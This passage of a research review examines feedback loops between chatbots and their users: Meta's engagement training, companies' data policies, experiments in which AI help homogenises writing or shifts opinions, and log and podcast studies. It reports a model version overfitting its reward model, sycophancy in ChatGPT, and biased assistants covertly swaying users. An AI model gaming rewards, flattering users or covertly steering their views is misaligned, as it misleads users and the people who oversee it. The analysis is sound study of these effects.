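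Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but in their table only six did. Breadth fell slightly in V8, by an amount chance could explain, and depth fell in V12. Five of the seven increases on each measure were statistically significant.

Some of these gains came from images rather than from training on people's preferences. V9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, about as much as V9's whole improvement. V10 began sending pictures unprompted, which also helped.

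Training on recent conversations did improve engagement in another A/B test. Meta trained one copy of a model on prompts from the latest version's conversations and another on prompts from older versions' conversations. The copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth and 1.6% higher on breadth. A company that wants engagement therefore has a good reason to keep training on new conversations, which is one of the conditions for a feedback loop.

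### The version that failed

On prompts from the public, the reward model scored V12's replies higher than V11's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version, but people who used V12 chatted less.

Nie and colleagues diagnose overfitting, meaning that the new version had learned the quirks of the reward model instead of what people enjoy. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. Enough training can push the chatbot to write unfamiliar replies, some of which get high scores by mistake, and further training then makes those replies more common. The warning sign came on internal prompts, where the reward model scored V12's replies higher in only 43.7% of comparisons.

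A reward model can also go out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on data up to 23 September 2024 predicted 61% of annotators' choices in live chats from its own latest batch. On the next batch, dated less than four weeks later, it predicted 50%, no better than guessing. Meta could keep the model useful only by continually adding new choices to its training data.

After V12, Nie and colleagues recommended keeping the preference rate below 65%, and they write that later versions did so. But V14 had a rate of 68.1% on public prompts and the biggest gain in breadth. V11 was also above the limit and did well. The gap between the two rates seems more informative. It was 27 points in V12, 11 in V14 and smaller in the others, but a single failure isn't enough to establish a reliable rule.

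### Why Meta stopped short of training on clicks

V12's reward model learned from annotators' choices, so its failure wasn't simply a case of users rewarding the wrong thing. But Meta also trained models to predict five user signals, including a heart, a thumbs-up and whether the person wrote again within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons besides the V12 failure:

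- People often don't rate a clarifying question, but give a thumbs-up to the full answer that follows. The model therefore learns to prefer long answers to useful questions.
- Like hearts, thumbs-ups often come at the end of a conversation, when both sides are saying thank you and goodbye. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- Some activities get far more positive ratings than others. A model can predict ratings well by recognising a romantic role-play, without learning which reply is better.
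- A user who was already happy may rate the next reply highly whatever its quality.

With more data, a model would only learn these patterns more accurately. The first two are more convincing because they also match what Han and colleagues found. But both papers come from Meta, and their findings might not apply to an office worker asking ChatGPT about a spreadsheet.

Meta still used users' reactions to shape its characters, but with a method that couldn't optimize for high predicted ratings as aggressively. It had models write several replies to a prompt, then ranked them using the annotators' reward model and the predicted chances that a user would give a thumbs-up and continue the chat. Meta then trained the next version to imitate the chosen replies.

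In a small study, those two signals mostly matched the annotators' reward model on which versions were better. This is some evidence against Han and colleagues' concern that paid raters don't represent users, at least when annotators are picking engaging replies.

### How a habit gets through

Some habits became more common without being rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. They attribute this to models copying the style of earlier turns in a conversation, since the training prompts were real conversations full of emojis.

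This is the closest the company records come to showing a habit reinforcing itself. A new version trains on logs that include an older version's replies, and the habit grows. This can happen even if users haven't picked up the habit themselves. Users may also have typed some of the emojis, though, and the experiment doesn't separate theirs from the chatbot's.

Meta could interrupt the process once it knew about it. The characters were also overusing phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", so engineers wrote a program to remove repetitive phrases from the training examples and prompts, which cut such phrases by 60% in live conversations. A slight preference for one side of a political argument would be much harder to spot in millions of conversations than an emoji or a stock phrase.

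Replies also became more positive, a trend that began before the public launch. The share with a positive tone rose from 47% in V1 to 56% in V7, the last version before the launch, and reached 63% in V8. Paid annotators and internal testers were apparently enough to make the characters more upbeat. Mass feedback may push a chatbot in a direction that ordinary preference training would have pushed it anyway.

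### What companies' policies allow

All the main companies let themselves train on at least some consumer chats, but under different conditions. The table draws on OpenAI's policy, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and, for Meta, Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) and Meta's page on business chats.

| Company | Does it train on ordinary chats? | What if a user gives feedback? |
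|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | It may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Google | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | It may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user allows it | It stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Meta | Yes; in 2024 only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out | It may use feedback to improve its AI |

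Anthropic now trains on users' chats unless they opt out, whereas before September 2025 it did so only if they had opted in, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Axios reported that Meta lets people delete their conversations with Meta AI and says it won't use deleted ones for future training. In December 2025, Facebook's privacy policy began to cover people's prompts to Meta's AI, its responses and their feedback, according to Naidu (2025) in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

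At OpenAI and Google, feedback can override a privacy setting, so the tastes of people who rate answers have slightly more influence than those of equally heavy users who opt out and never rate any.

Google also says that human reviewers read some of the chats, judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Users still choose the topics, but the reviewers decide what makes a good answer, without depending on users' ratings or their own words.

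These policies explain what companies may do, which can be much more than they actually do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European Union law requires companies to publish a summary of the data behind each new general-purpose model, using a template that asks whether they trained it on users' interactions. Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that OpenAI answered yes for GPT-5.5 and Meta for Muse Spark. But the template doesn't ask how much user data a company used, and nobody audits the answers. By Maynard's account, OpenAI's yes covers data from products such as ChatGPT but not logs of interactions with its models, and it's hard to tell what user data that leaves.

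By August 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries and believed 20 more were missing. They gave most of the summaries they graded a C for transparency (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). In their notes on Claude Opus 5, they point out that Anthropic doesn't list the services from which it collected user data.

The summaries may also miss changes like the one that caused trouble in April 2025. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and all later releases in its life cycle. If OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings during that cycle, it might not publish a new summary.

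### Opinions and the missing tests

OpenAI and Meta measured what they needed to run a product, such as ratings, return visits, length of use, helpfulness and safety. Meta also showed in a controlled comparison that user feedback changes a chatbot's tone. The evidence on agreement is less precise. OpenAI withdrew HH for being sycophantic but never published how much more often it agreed with users. None of these records measures whether the chatbots' opinions, or their users' opinions, became more alike.

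ChatGPT became more flattering and Meta's models became more cheerful, which are similar changes in tone even though the two companies have different users and collected different kinds of feedback. If people everywhere reward warmth, feedback could make rival chatbots sound more alike. Their judgments could become less alike, however, if the chatbots also learn to agree with each user.

Meta's three models, which differed only in the weight given to hearts from users (0, 0.1 or 0.3), would have been ideal for testing whether training on hearts biases a chatbot's answers. Researchers could have asked each model the same contested questions many times, with and without a hint of the user's own view. If the answers leaned further in one direction as the weight increased, the hearts would almost certainly have been the cause. Surveys of each model's users could have shown whether their opinions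 changed too.

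## Experiments with people: whether users take on a chatbot's views

A chatbot's habits can return to it through training only if users first pick them up. To test whether users do, researchers give some people, usually chosen at random, an AI to work with and compare them with people who work without one. AI help tends to make people's writing more alike, and a one-sided writing assistant can shift its users' opinions somewhat. There is much less evidence on whether either effect lasts.

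### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

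Writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those who worked alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how suitable and publishable the story was. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Less creative writers, as measured by the unrelated-words test, gained the most, while the most creative gained little or nothing.

The assisted stories were also more alike, so readers got less variety even though each writer had a good reason to take the help. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unassisted stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The assisted stories were also about 4 points closer to GPT-4's ideas than the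 unassisted ones, which suggests that writers stuck fairly close to what they were given.

The effect may depend on who does the creative work. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people wrote a story alone on the first day and with AI on the second, under one of several randomly assigned arrangements. When the AI did most of the creative work, the average similarity of the stories' genres rose from 0.53 to about 0.59. When people helped develop the idea and the outline, the similarity didn't rise significantly. This doesn't contradict Doshi and Hauser's result, because genre is a coarse measure: two romances can have the same plot or completely different ones.

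Moon, Green and Kushlev, in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, measured how many new ideas each additional text adds to a collection, which they call the "diversity growth rate". If residents write essays about closing the main street, the fiftieth might still contain a new point, whereas it might add nothing if a chatbot writes them all. Across 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, so the gap in variety widens as the collection grows.

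However, Moon and colleagues compared essays written by people with essays written by a chatbot, rather than comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't. Their result shows what colleges would lose if applicants had chatbots write their entire essays. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* reports that essays written with a chatbot's help used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas.

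De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. They found that work done with AI was slightly more similar. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an effect size (d) of 0.33, which means the two groups' average similarity scores differed by about a third of the typical spread within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted piece resembles other people's work more than about 63% of unassisted pieces do.

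Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. That task is closer to what a town council might ask of a chatbot than listing unusual uses for a paperclip.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

A shared assistant can also make people from different cultures write more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, and randomly gave some of them autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers didn't tell the model to favour any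 culture, but its first suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi for favourite food and Christmas for favourite festival.

The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). A program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 90.6% of the essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. On the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Those emails don't call for a dish or festival that would reveal the writer's country, so the AI seems to have changed the style as well as the subject matter.

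Essays written with AI also lost detail. One Indian participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, and another explained how to make biryani in the Malabar style. A Diwali essay written with AI mentioned family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", and a biryani essay praised "rich flavors and spices".

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Indians moved towards American writing more than the reverse. The similarity between the two groups' essays rose by an effect size (d) of 0.22 when only the Indians had AI, and by 0.12 when only the Americans had it. This may be because the Indians accepted more of the suggestions, so that AI text made up 53% of their average essay, compared with 42% for the Americans. The difference is less certain than it appears from the statistics, because the main test of similarity treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent even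 though the same 118 people wrote all of them.

The experiment provides little evidence that anyone's tastes changed. No Indian participant chose sushi without AI, while sushi appeared in three essays written with it. Among Indians, 54% of those writing without AI wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of those using it. With groups of 24 and 36 people, chance could easily explain that difference.

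Much of the similarity must come from GPT-4o's own phrases appearing in many people's essays. This matters for judging whether AI changes how people think, but it matters less for a feedback loop through web text, because a model trained on those essays would learn the phrases whether or not the writers had adopted them as their own.

### When the chatbot is taken away

If users absorb a chatbot's habits, their work should still resemble one another's after they stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes a seven-day experiment with 61 college students and a follow-up 30 days later. One group used ChatGPT for creative tasks and the other worked alone. Over five days, the students with ChatGPT performed better. When they had to work without it on day 7 and again at the follow-up, their performance fell back to its starting level, but their ideas remained more alike.

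So the drawback remained after the students lost the benefit. That would be an important finding if it held up, but 61 students are too few to settle the matter. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a carry-over in the few studies that gave people new tasks afterwards, but they call the evidence preliminary.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People can write similar stories and still disagree about politics, so opinions need separate experiments. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 American adults to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A randomly chosen third wrote without help. The rest got suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

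Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it's bad. Convenience explains part of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But it was still about half that size among those who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

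The assistant also affected the views people reported in a survey after the task. In the unassisted group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

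Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task because they worried that people would feel committed to their answers. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, but without knowing each person's initial opinion, we can't tell whether the assistant changed firm opinions or mostly swayed people who were undecided. The researchers also chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views.

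Some of the same researchers addressed both problems in a larger study. They first released it as *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) and published it in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments.

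In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who got suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point more in favour of it, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. For a third group, reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so writing alongside the AI seems to add to the effect of the arguments themselves.

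Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. These people weren't a random sample, so comparing them with the control group could be misleading. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started out more opposed to testing than average, and the comparison would understate how much their opinions shifted.

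In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the task. The topics were more divisive, including the death penalty and fracking, and the model was GPT-4. People who had AI help still moved towards the model's side, while the control group didn't. Telling people about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference. About three-quarters of those who had AI help found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

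The biased assistants in these experiments may influence people much more than ordinary chatbots do. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, raters found that 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned side. Most chatbots are rarely that one-sided unless someone tells them to be, so an ordinary leaning would probably sway people less.

A small shift could still matter if it moved everyone in the same direction. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania are enough to flip an election. But the experiments didn't involve voting, and moving half a point on a survey about fracking is a much smaller change than switching parties.

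### Arguing with a chatbot

Open debate seems to change people less. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues gave each of 266 American adults one of 50 controversial topics and randomly assigned them to three groups. Two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side. For one of these groups, the chatbot also had a profile of each user, including age, education and opinions. The third group read an opposing statement and could search the web.

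People rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers had the chatbot rate its own position at the end. The table shows the average change on a five-point scale, counting movement in either direction.

| Group | Change in people's ratings | Change in the chatbot's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated a standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated a personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

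Jiang, Guo and colleagues conclude that people barely shifted, because those who debated a chatbot didn't change significantly more than those who read a statement. They also write that personalisation amplified the shifts in both people and the chatbot, but the evidence for that is weak. People's shifts differed by only 0.06 points between the two chatbot groups, which means very little in groups of just over 80. The chatbot's shift was 0.29 points larger with personalisation, but a difference of that size would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

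The conclusion that people barely moved also depends on how the researchers measured change. Their measure treats a one-point move towards the chatbot the same as a one-point move away, and it also counts people who just answer a little differently the second time. The gap between person and chatbot is a better measure. In the standard group it shrank by 1.75 points, from 3.46 to 1.71. The chatbot's movement accounts for at most 1.19 of that, so people moved at least 0.56 points towards it on average. With the personalised chatbot, the same calculation gives at least 0.42 points.

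People who only read a statement may have moved just as far in the same direction. But the researchers report that the standard group's gap narrowed by 1.77 points after allowing for the change in the control group. Taken literally, this means the control group's gap hardly narrowed and debating a chatbot moved people about half a point further than reading did, which would be close to the effect of the biased autocomplete. Finding out would require analyzing the direction of each person's change.

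The chatbot's starting position helps explain its larger shift. The researchers had put it on the opposite side from the user, usually near the end of the scale, so it had little room to move except towards the user. The shift also ended with the conversation. Nobody retrained GPT-4o, so the next user got the same model. A company would have to train the model on the transcripts to make the change permanent.

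A chatbot that agrees with users can still influence them by making them more certain that they're right. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, which reported that sycophantic chatbots can make people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair the relationship. People also trusted these chatbots more and preferred them, so training on users' ratings could reward sycophancy.

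### A bias that grows between people and a machine

The closest laboratory version of a full feedback loop comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their main experiment passed a small bias from people to an AI and then on to new people:

1. Fifty people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second at a time, and said whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time.
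2. The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on those 5,000 answers. It then judged 65.3% of new groups to be more sad.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone, and then did 300 more rounds in which they answered first, saw the network's answer and could change their own.

In a parallel experiment, people replaced the network. They studied the first group's answers and judged new faces, and the researchers showed these judgments to another set of participants. The table gives the share of groups judged "more sad" in each version.

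| Stage | With a neural network | With people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New people, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New people, while seeing the answers from the second stage | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The 56.3% includes only the answers people gave before they saw the network's judgment of the same faces, so people had learned to see the faces as sadder and weren't just copying the network. The share also grew over the session, from 50.7% in the first 50 rounds to 61.4% in the last 50, while the bias didn't grow when only people were involved.

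The network amplified the bias because the first group's answers were correct only 63% of the time. With labels this noisy, it could improve its predictions by predicting "more sad" in uncertain cases. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training two more networks. The one trained on labels that were accurate apart from a 3% bias towards sadness showed the same 3% bias, while the one trained on random labels with that bias classified every group as sad. Preference training can turn a small majority into near-unanimity for the same reason.

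Believing that the answers came from an AI also influenced people. When the researchers said that the network's answers came from another person, the share of "more sad" judgments reached only 55.3% by the end of the session, rather than 61.4%. When the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's, it reached 54.6%. Both the network's stronger, more consistent bias and its label as an AI therefore seem to have contributed to the shift.

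### One turn of the loop

Glickman and Sharot's experiment included three of the four stages of a feedback loop: an AI had a bias, people adopted it, and the researchers recorded their changed answers. But the researchers didn't train a second network on those answers, so they didn't test whether the bias would keep growing.

The first group's bias was 3.1 points above an even split. The network multiplied it by about five, and the new people absorbed about 42% of the result, or 6.4 points. If a second round and later ones worked the same way, the bias would roughly double each time until it neared the maximum.

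The people a chatbot has just influenced supply only part of its training data. If they supply 10% of the answers for the next network and people with the original 3.1-point bias supply the rest, the bias rises to 7.1 points in the second round and levels off at about 7.3. Most of the growth comes from the first round of training, before any feedback from people the AI has influenced.

The network also differs from a chatbot in ways that probably exaggerate the amplification. It learned only from the first group's answers, whereas a chatbot learns from many sources. Its users made hundreds of quick guesses about something they couldn't check and had no reason to care about. Someone who owns a shop on the main street knows the subject and has a stake in the answer, so they might be much harder to influence.

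Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests that how much of an algorithm's bias people absorb varies a lot. People estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, and worked with an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 points on average. Their own bias rose by only 2 points, or about 8% of the algorithm's. In a follow-up with more rounds, their bias was 5 points. When people worked with an accurate algorithm, their own estimates became more accurate, so the same kind of learning can correct mistakes too.

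The researchers also used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. Participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of the generated pictures, and then picked again. The share of picks that were White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, but fell slightly in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead. This is better evidence about everyday AI, but it tests only how the pictures influence people, because nobody trained Stable Diffusion on the participants' choices.

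*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that stereotypes could reverse as well as strengthen in an experiment with generative AI, so bias doesn't always grow when people use an AI.

### Short sessions and older models

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, while many people have used chatbots for years. Longer use could have a larger effect, since the biases in Glickman and Sharot's experiments grew as people spent more time with the AI. But regular users also have more chances to notice mistakes, compare answers and hear other views. A survey taken right after the task can't show which effect is stronger. Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether the bias lasted, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Their second experiment ran for several weeks, but people used the assistant only once.

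How much it matters whether a chatbot's influence on people lasts depends on how that influence gets back into training. If people publish what they write with a chatbot, its phrases and arguments can enter the next model's training data even if the writers change their minds the next day. The chatbot can influence later ratings or unassisted writing only if the change in people lasts until they rate or write something else. The study of 61 students is the only one here that followed people for a month, and it measured creative ideas, not opinions.

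The opinion experiments also used models several generations behind the chatbots people use now: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Biased assistants built on each of the first three shifted opinions, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to one model. Newer models probably argue better, which could make them more influential, but some are also more careful to avoid taking sides.

Longer experiments have become harder to control because so many people now use chatbots. People in a control group may use one at home during a study that lasts weeks, or may have picked up its habits before the study began. Either would make the groups more alike, so the chatbot's influence would look smaller than it is.

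## Observed use: signs of a loop in chat logs, speech and web text

A feedback loop between chatbots and their users should leave traces in what people type, say and publish. Records of all three cover years and millions of people, far more than any experiment. But nobody randomly assigned people to use chatbots, so researchers can more easily show that something changed than explain why.

### A test on a year of conversations

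Qiu and colleagues, who proposed the lock-in model, also looked for a loop in real conversations. They used WildChat, a public collection from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. The version they used holds 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year.

The researchers predicted that if chatbots narrow their users' thinking, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied over time. They also predicted that if each new version of the model learns from users whose thinking has narrowed, the trend in variety should turn downward when a new version replaces the old one.

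To measure variety, they took these steps:

1. They removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, because most of these probably came from software using the site as a free service.
2. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation", and kept the user's concepts separate from the chatbot's. This produced about 5.4 million concepts.
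3. A clustering program arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broader groups nearer the root.
4. Another model picked out the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The main analysis used only these "value-laden" concepts.
5. The researchers scored how widely the concepts in users' messages were spread over the tree.

The score, which they call lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie. Baptism and confession might share a small branch about Christian practice, while baptism and income tax might have nothing in common but the whole tree. The formula is:

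diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of tree / size of smallest shared branch]) / log(size of tree)

In a tree of 10,000 concepts, the score is 1 if no two concepts in users' messages share a branch smaller than the whole tree, 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair has 100 concepts, and 0 if everyone mentions the same concept.

Because the formula takes the average before the logarithm, a few close matches can lower the score sharply. If one concept makes up a tenth of everything users mention and the rest are all unrelated, about 1% of pairs are identical, which is enough to cut the score from 1 to 0.5. An election or a war that many people ask about could therefore lower the score a lot, even if their other questions were as varied as before.

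Qiu and colleagues tested the second prediction with a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to the scores before a version change and another to the scores after it, then checked whether the slope changed on that date. Most other influences, such as people getting used to chatbots, act gradually and shouldn't change the slope on a particular day. The researchers used the dates when WildChat switched versions, usually some time after OpenAI's release, so publicity around a launch is a less likely explanation for any change in slope.

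The paper's summary describes "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", but this test measures a change in slope. If diversity rises by two points a month before an update and one point a month afterwards, the slope has fallen even though diversity is still growing.

### Mixed results

On the main measure, every result in this table was statistically significant:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
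| Variety of value-laden concepts over the year | Fell | Rose |
| Variety of all concepts over the year | Fell | Fell |
| Value-laden trend at version changes | Turned down at the one tested | Turned down at both |

The rise among GPT-3.5 users fits poorly with the first prediction. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have found more uses for chatbots, which would increase variety and could hide the effect of a loop. They also consider whether users moved some kinds of tasks from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden concepts. If other factors can hide the loop, the case for it depends mostly on the bends at the three version changes.

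The researchers repeated the tests with five other combinations of measure and data. The downward turns at the GPT-4 update and the first GPT-3.5 update mostly held up. The turn at the second GPT-3.5 update was significant on only two of the six measures, and on one it was upward but not significant.

The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to see whether each person's messages became less varied after an update, adjusting for the date, the user's language, the length of the conversations and other differences. The estimated effect on variety was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, which had enough data for 181 users, a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if updates had no effect.

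The six negative estimates are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because they come from overlapping sets of messages by many of the same people. The two significant results also came from measures that Qiu and colleagues had treated as secondary because they sort concepts into separate topics and ignore how closely the topics are related.

### Who was using WildChat

OpenAI may not have trained its models on the WildChat conversations. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat resembles the use of GPT in general. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. They compared a larger release of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found big differences.

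Even people who used WildChat on only a few days had interests like those of committed users. Creative writing made up 21.6% of their conversations, compared with 3.5% for occasional Copilot users, and programming made up 14.5%, compared with 5.1%. Travel made up 0.6%, compared with 3.2%. Copilot is an imperfect stand-in for ChatGPT because it came with a search engine, but WildChat is clearly an unusual sample. The ideas of WildChat users could narrow while those of the people whose data trained GPT-4 didn't, or the other way round.

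The mix of tasks in WildChat also changed. Requests to write something grew from 22.8% of conversations in early 2023 to 55.3% by the summer of 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson found that in Copilot, such trends came mainly from new users with different habits. Individual users' habits barely changed over six months, while usage across the whole population changed about three times as much. The variety of messages across all users can therefore fall even if no individual's ideas have narrowed.

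The kink design deals with this problem only if newcomers arrive gradually. Following the same people avoids the problem, so the weak results for individual users matter a lot.

### Habits that look like a loop

People may also narrow their own range simply by settling into a routine. As Copilot users kept using the chatbot, the number of different tasks and subjects they brought to it fell by 10% to 30%. In WildChat, light and moderate users broadened their range instead.

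Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied routines in WildChat using the opening messages of about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. In "Please write a poem about rain", for example, the task is the poem and the reusable phrasing is "Please". Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five conversations, though they kept bringing new tasks.

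Zhu and colleagues found that each user settled into a different way of phrasing requests, and that users' phrasing didn't grow more alike. Their phrasing should have grown more alike if everyone were absorbing one chatbot's way of writing. This is evidence against convergence in phrasing, though it doesn't rule out convergence in users' ideas.

The study also included 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed more from their last messages to GPT-3.5 than those last messages differed from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to experimenting. People could also have switched from one fixed style to another, since the comparison doesn't measure how much the GPT-4 messages varied. Either way, a new model may disrupt people's habits for reasons unrelated to its training on user data. This could also explain some of the bends that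 Qiu and colleagues found.

### Questions are not beliefs

Even a perfect measurement of the concepts in users' messages would reveal little about their opinions. A shopkeeper who asks for arguments against closing the main street and a cyclist who asks for arguments in favour both mention traffic, trade and air quality, despite their opposing views. If the shopkeeper later adopted the cyclist's view, the score might not change.

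Users' messages can also become less varied because the chatbot's replies have. Qiu and colleagues counted concepts from all of a user's messages, including follow-up questions. If a new version of the chatbot raises the same three points with everyone, more people will ask about those points, whether or not they are convinced.

The researchers acknowledge many of these limits. They call their results early-stage evidence, warn that other events around the same dates could have affected them, and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". But they also call the study the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs, which goes well beyond what they measured. At most, the test gives weak evidence for the loop's second link, that users absorb something from a chatbot. It can't show that a company collected the changed messages or that training on them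 made the next version narrower.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer logs. The larger WildChat release runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 onwards because automated requests had flooded the site. They didn't measure the variety of concepts in the earlier data. The only direct test therefore covers models now several generations old.

### ChatGPT's words in human speech

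There is better evidence that people absorb a chatbot's vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), because people can paste ChatGPT's words into an essay but not into an unscripted conversation. A revised version covers episodes up to April 2026.

The researchers had GPT models edit human-written texts from before ChatGPT existed and noted which words the models added most often. "Delve" ranked at or near the top, along with words such as "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous". They then transcribed podcasts and used software to select 824,634 episodes of spontaneous conversation.

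For each word, the researchers estimated how often people would have said it if ChatGPT had never come out. They based the estimate on a weighted mix of words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid, chosen so that the mix's frequency closely tracked the word's before November 2022. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below this estimate.

| Type of podcast | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
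|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The rise is clearest in science and technology, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 63%. In education the rise narrowly missed statistical significance, and sports podcasts showed a slight decline.

Words other than "delve" also spread. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. The researchers repeated the analysis using 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no similar rise, so a trend already under way is an unlikely explanation.

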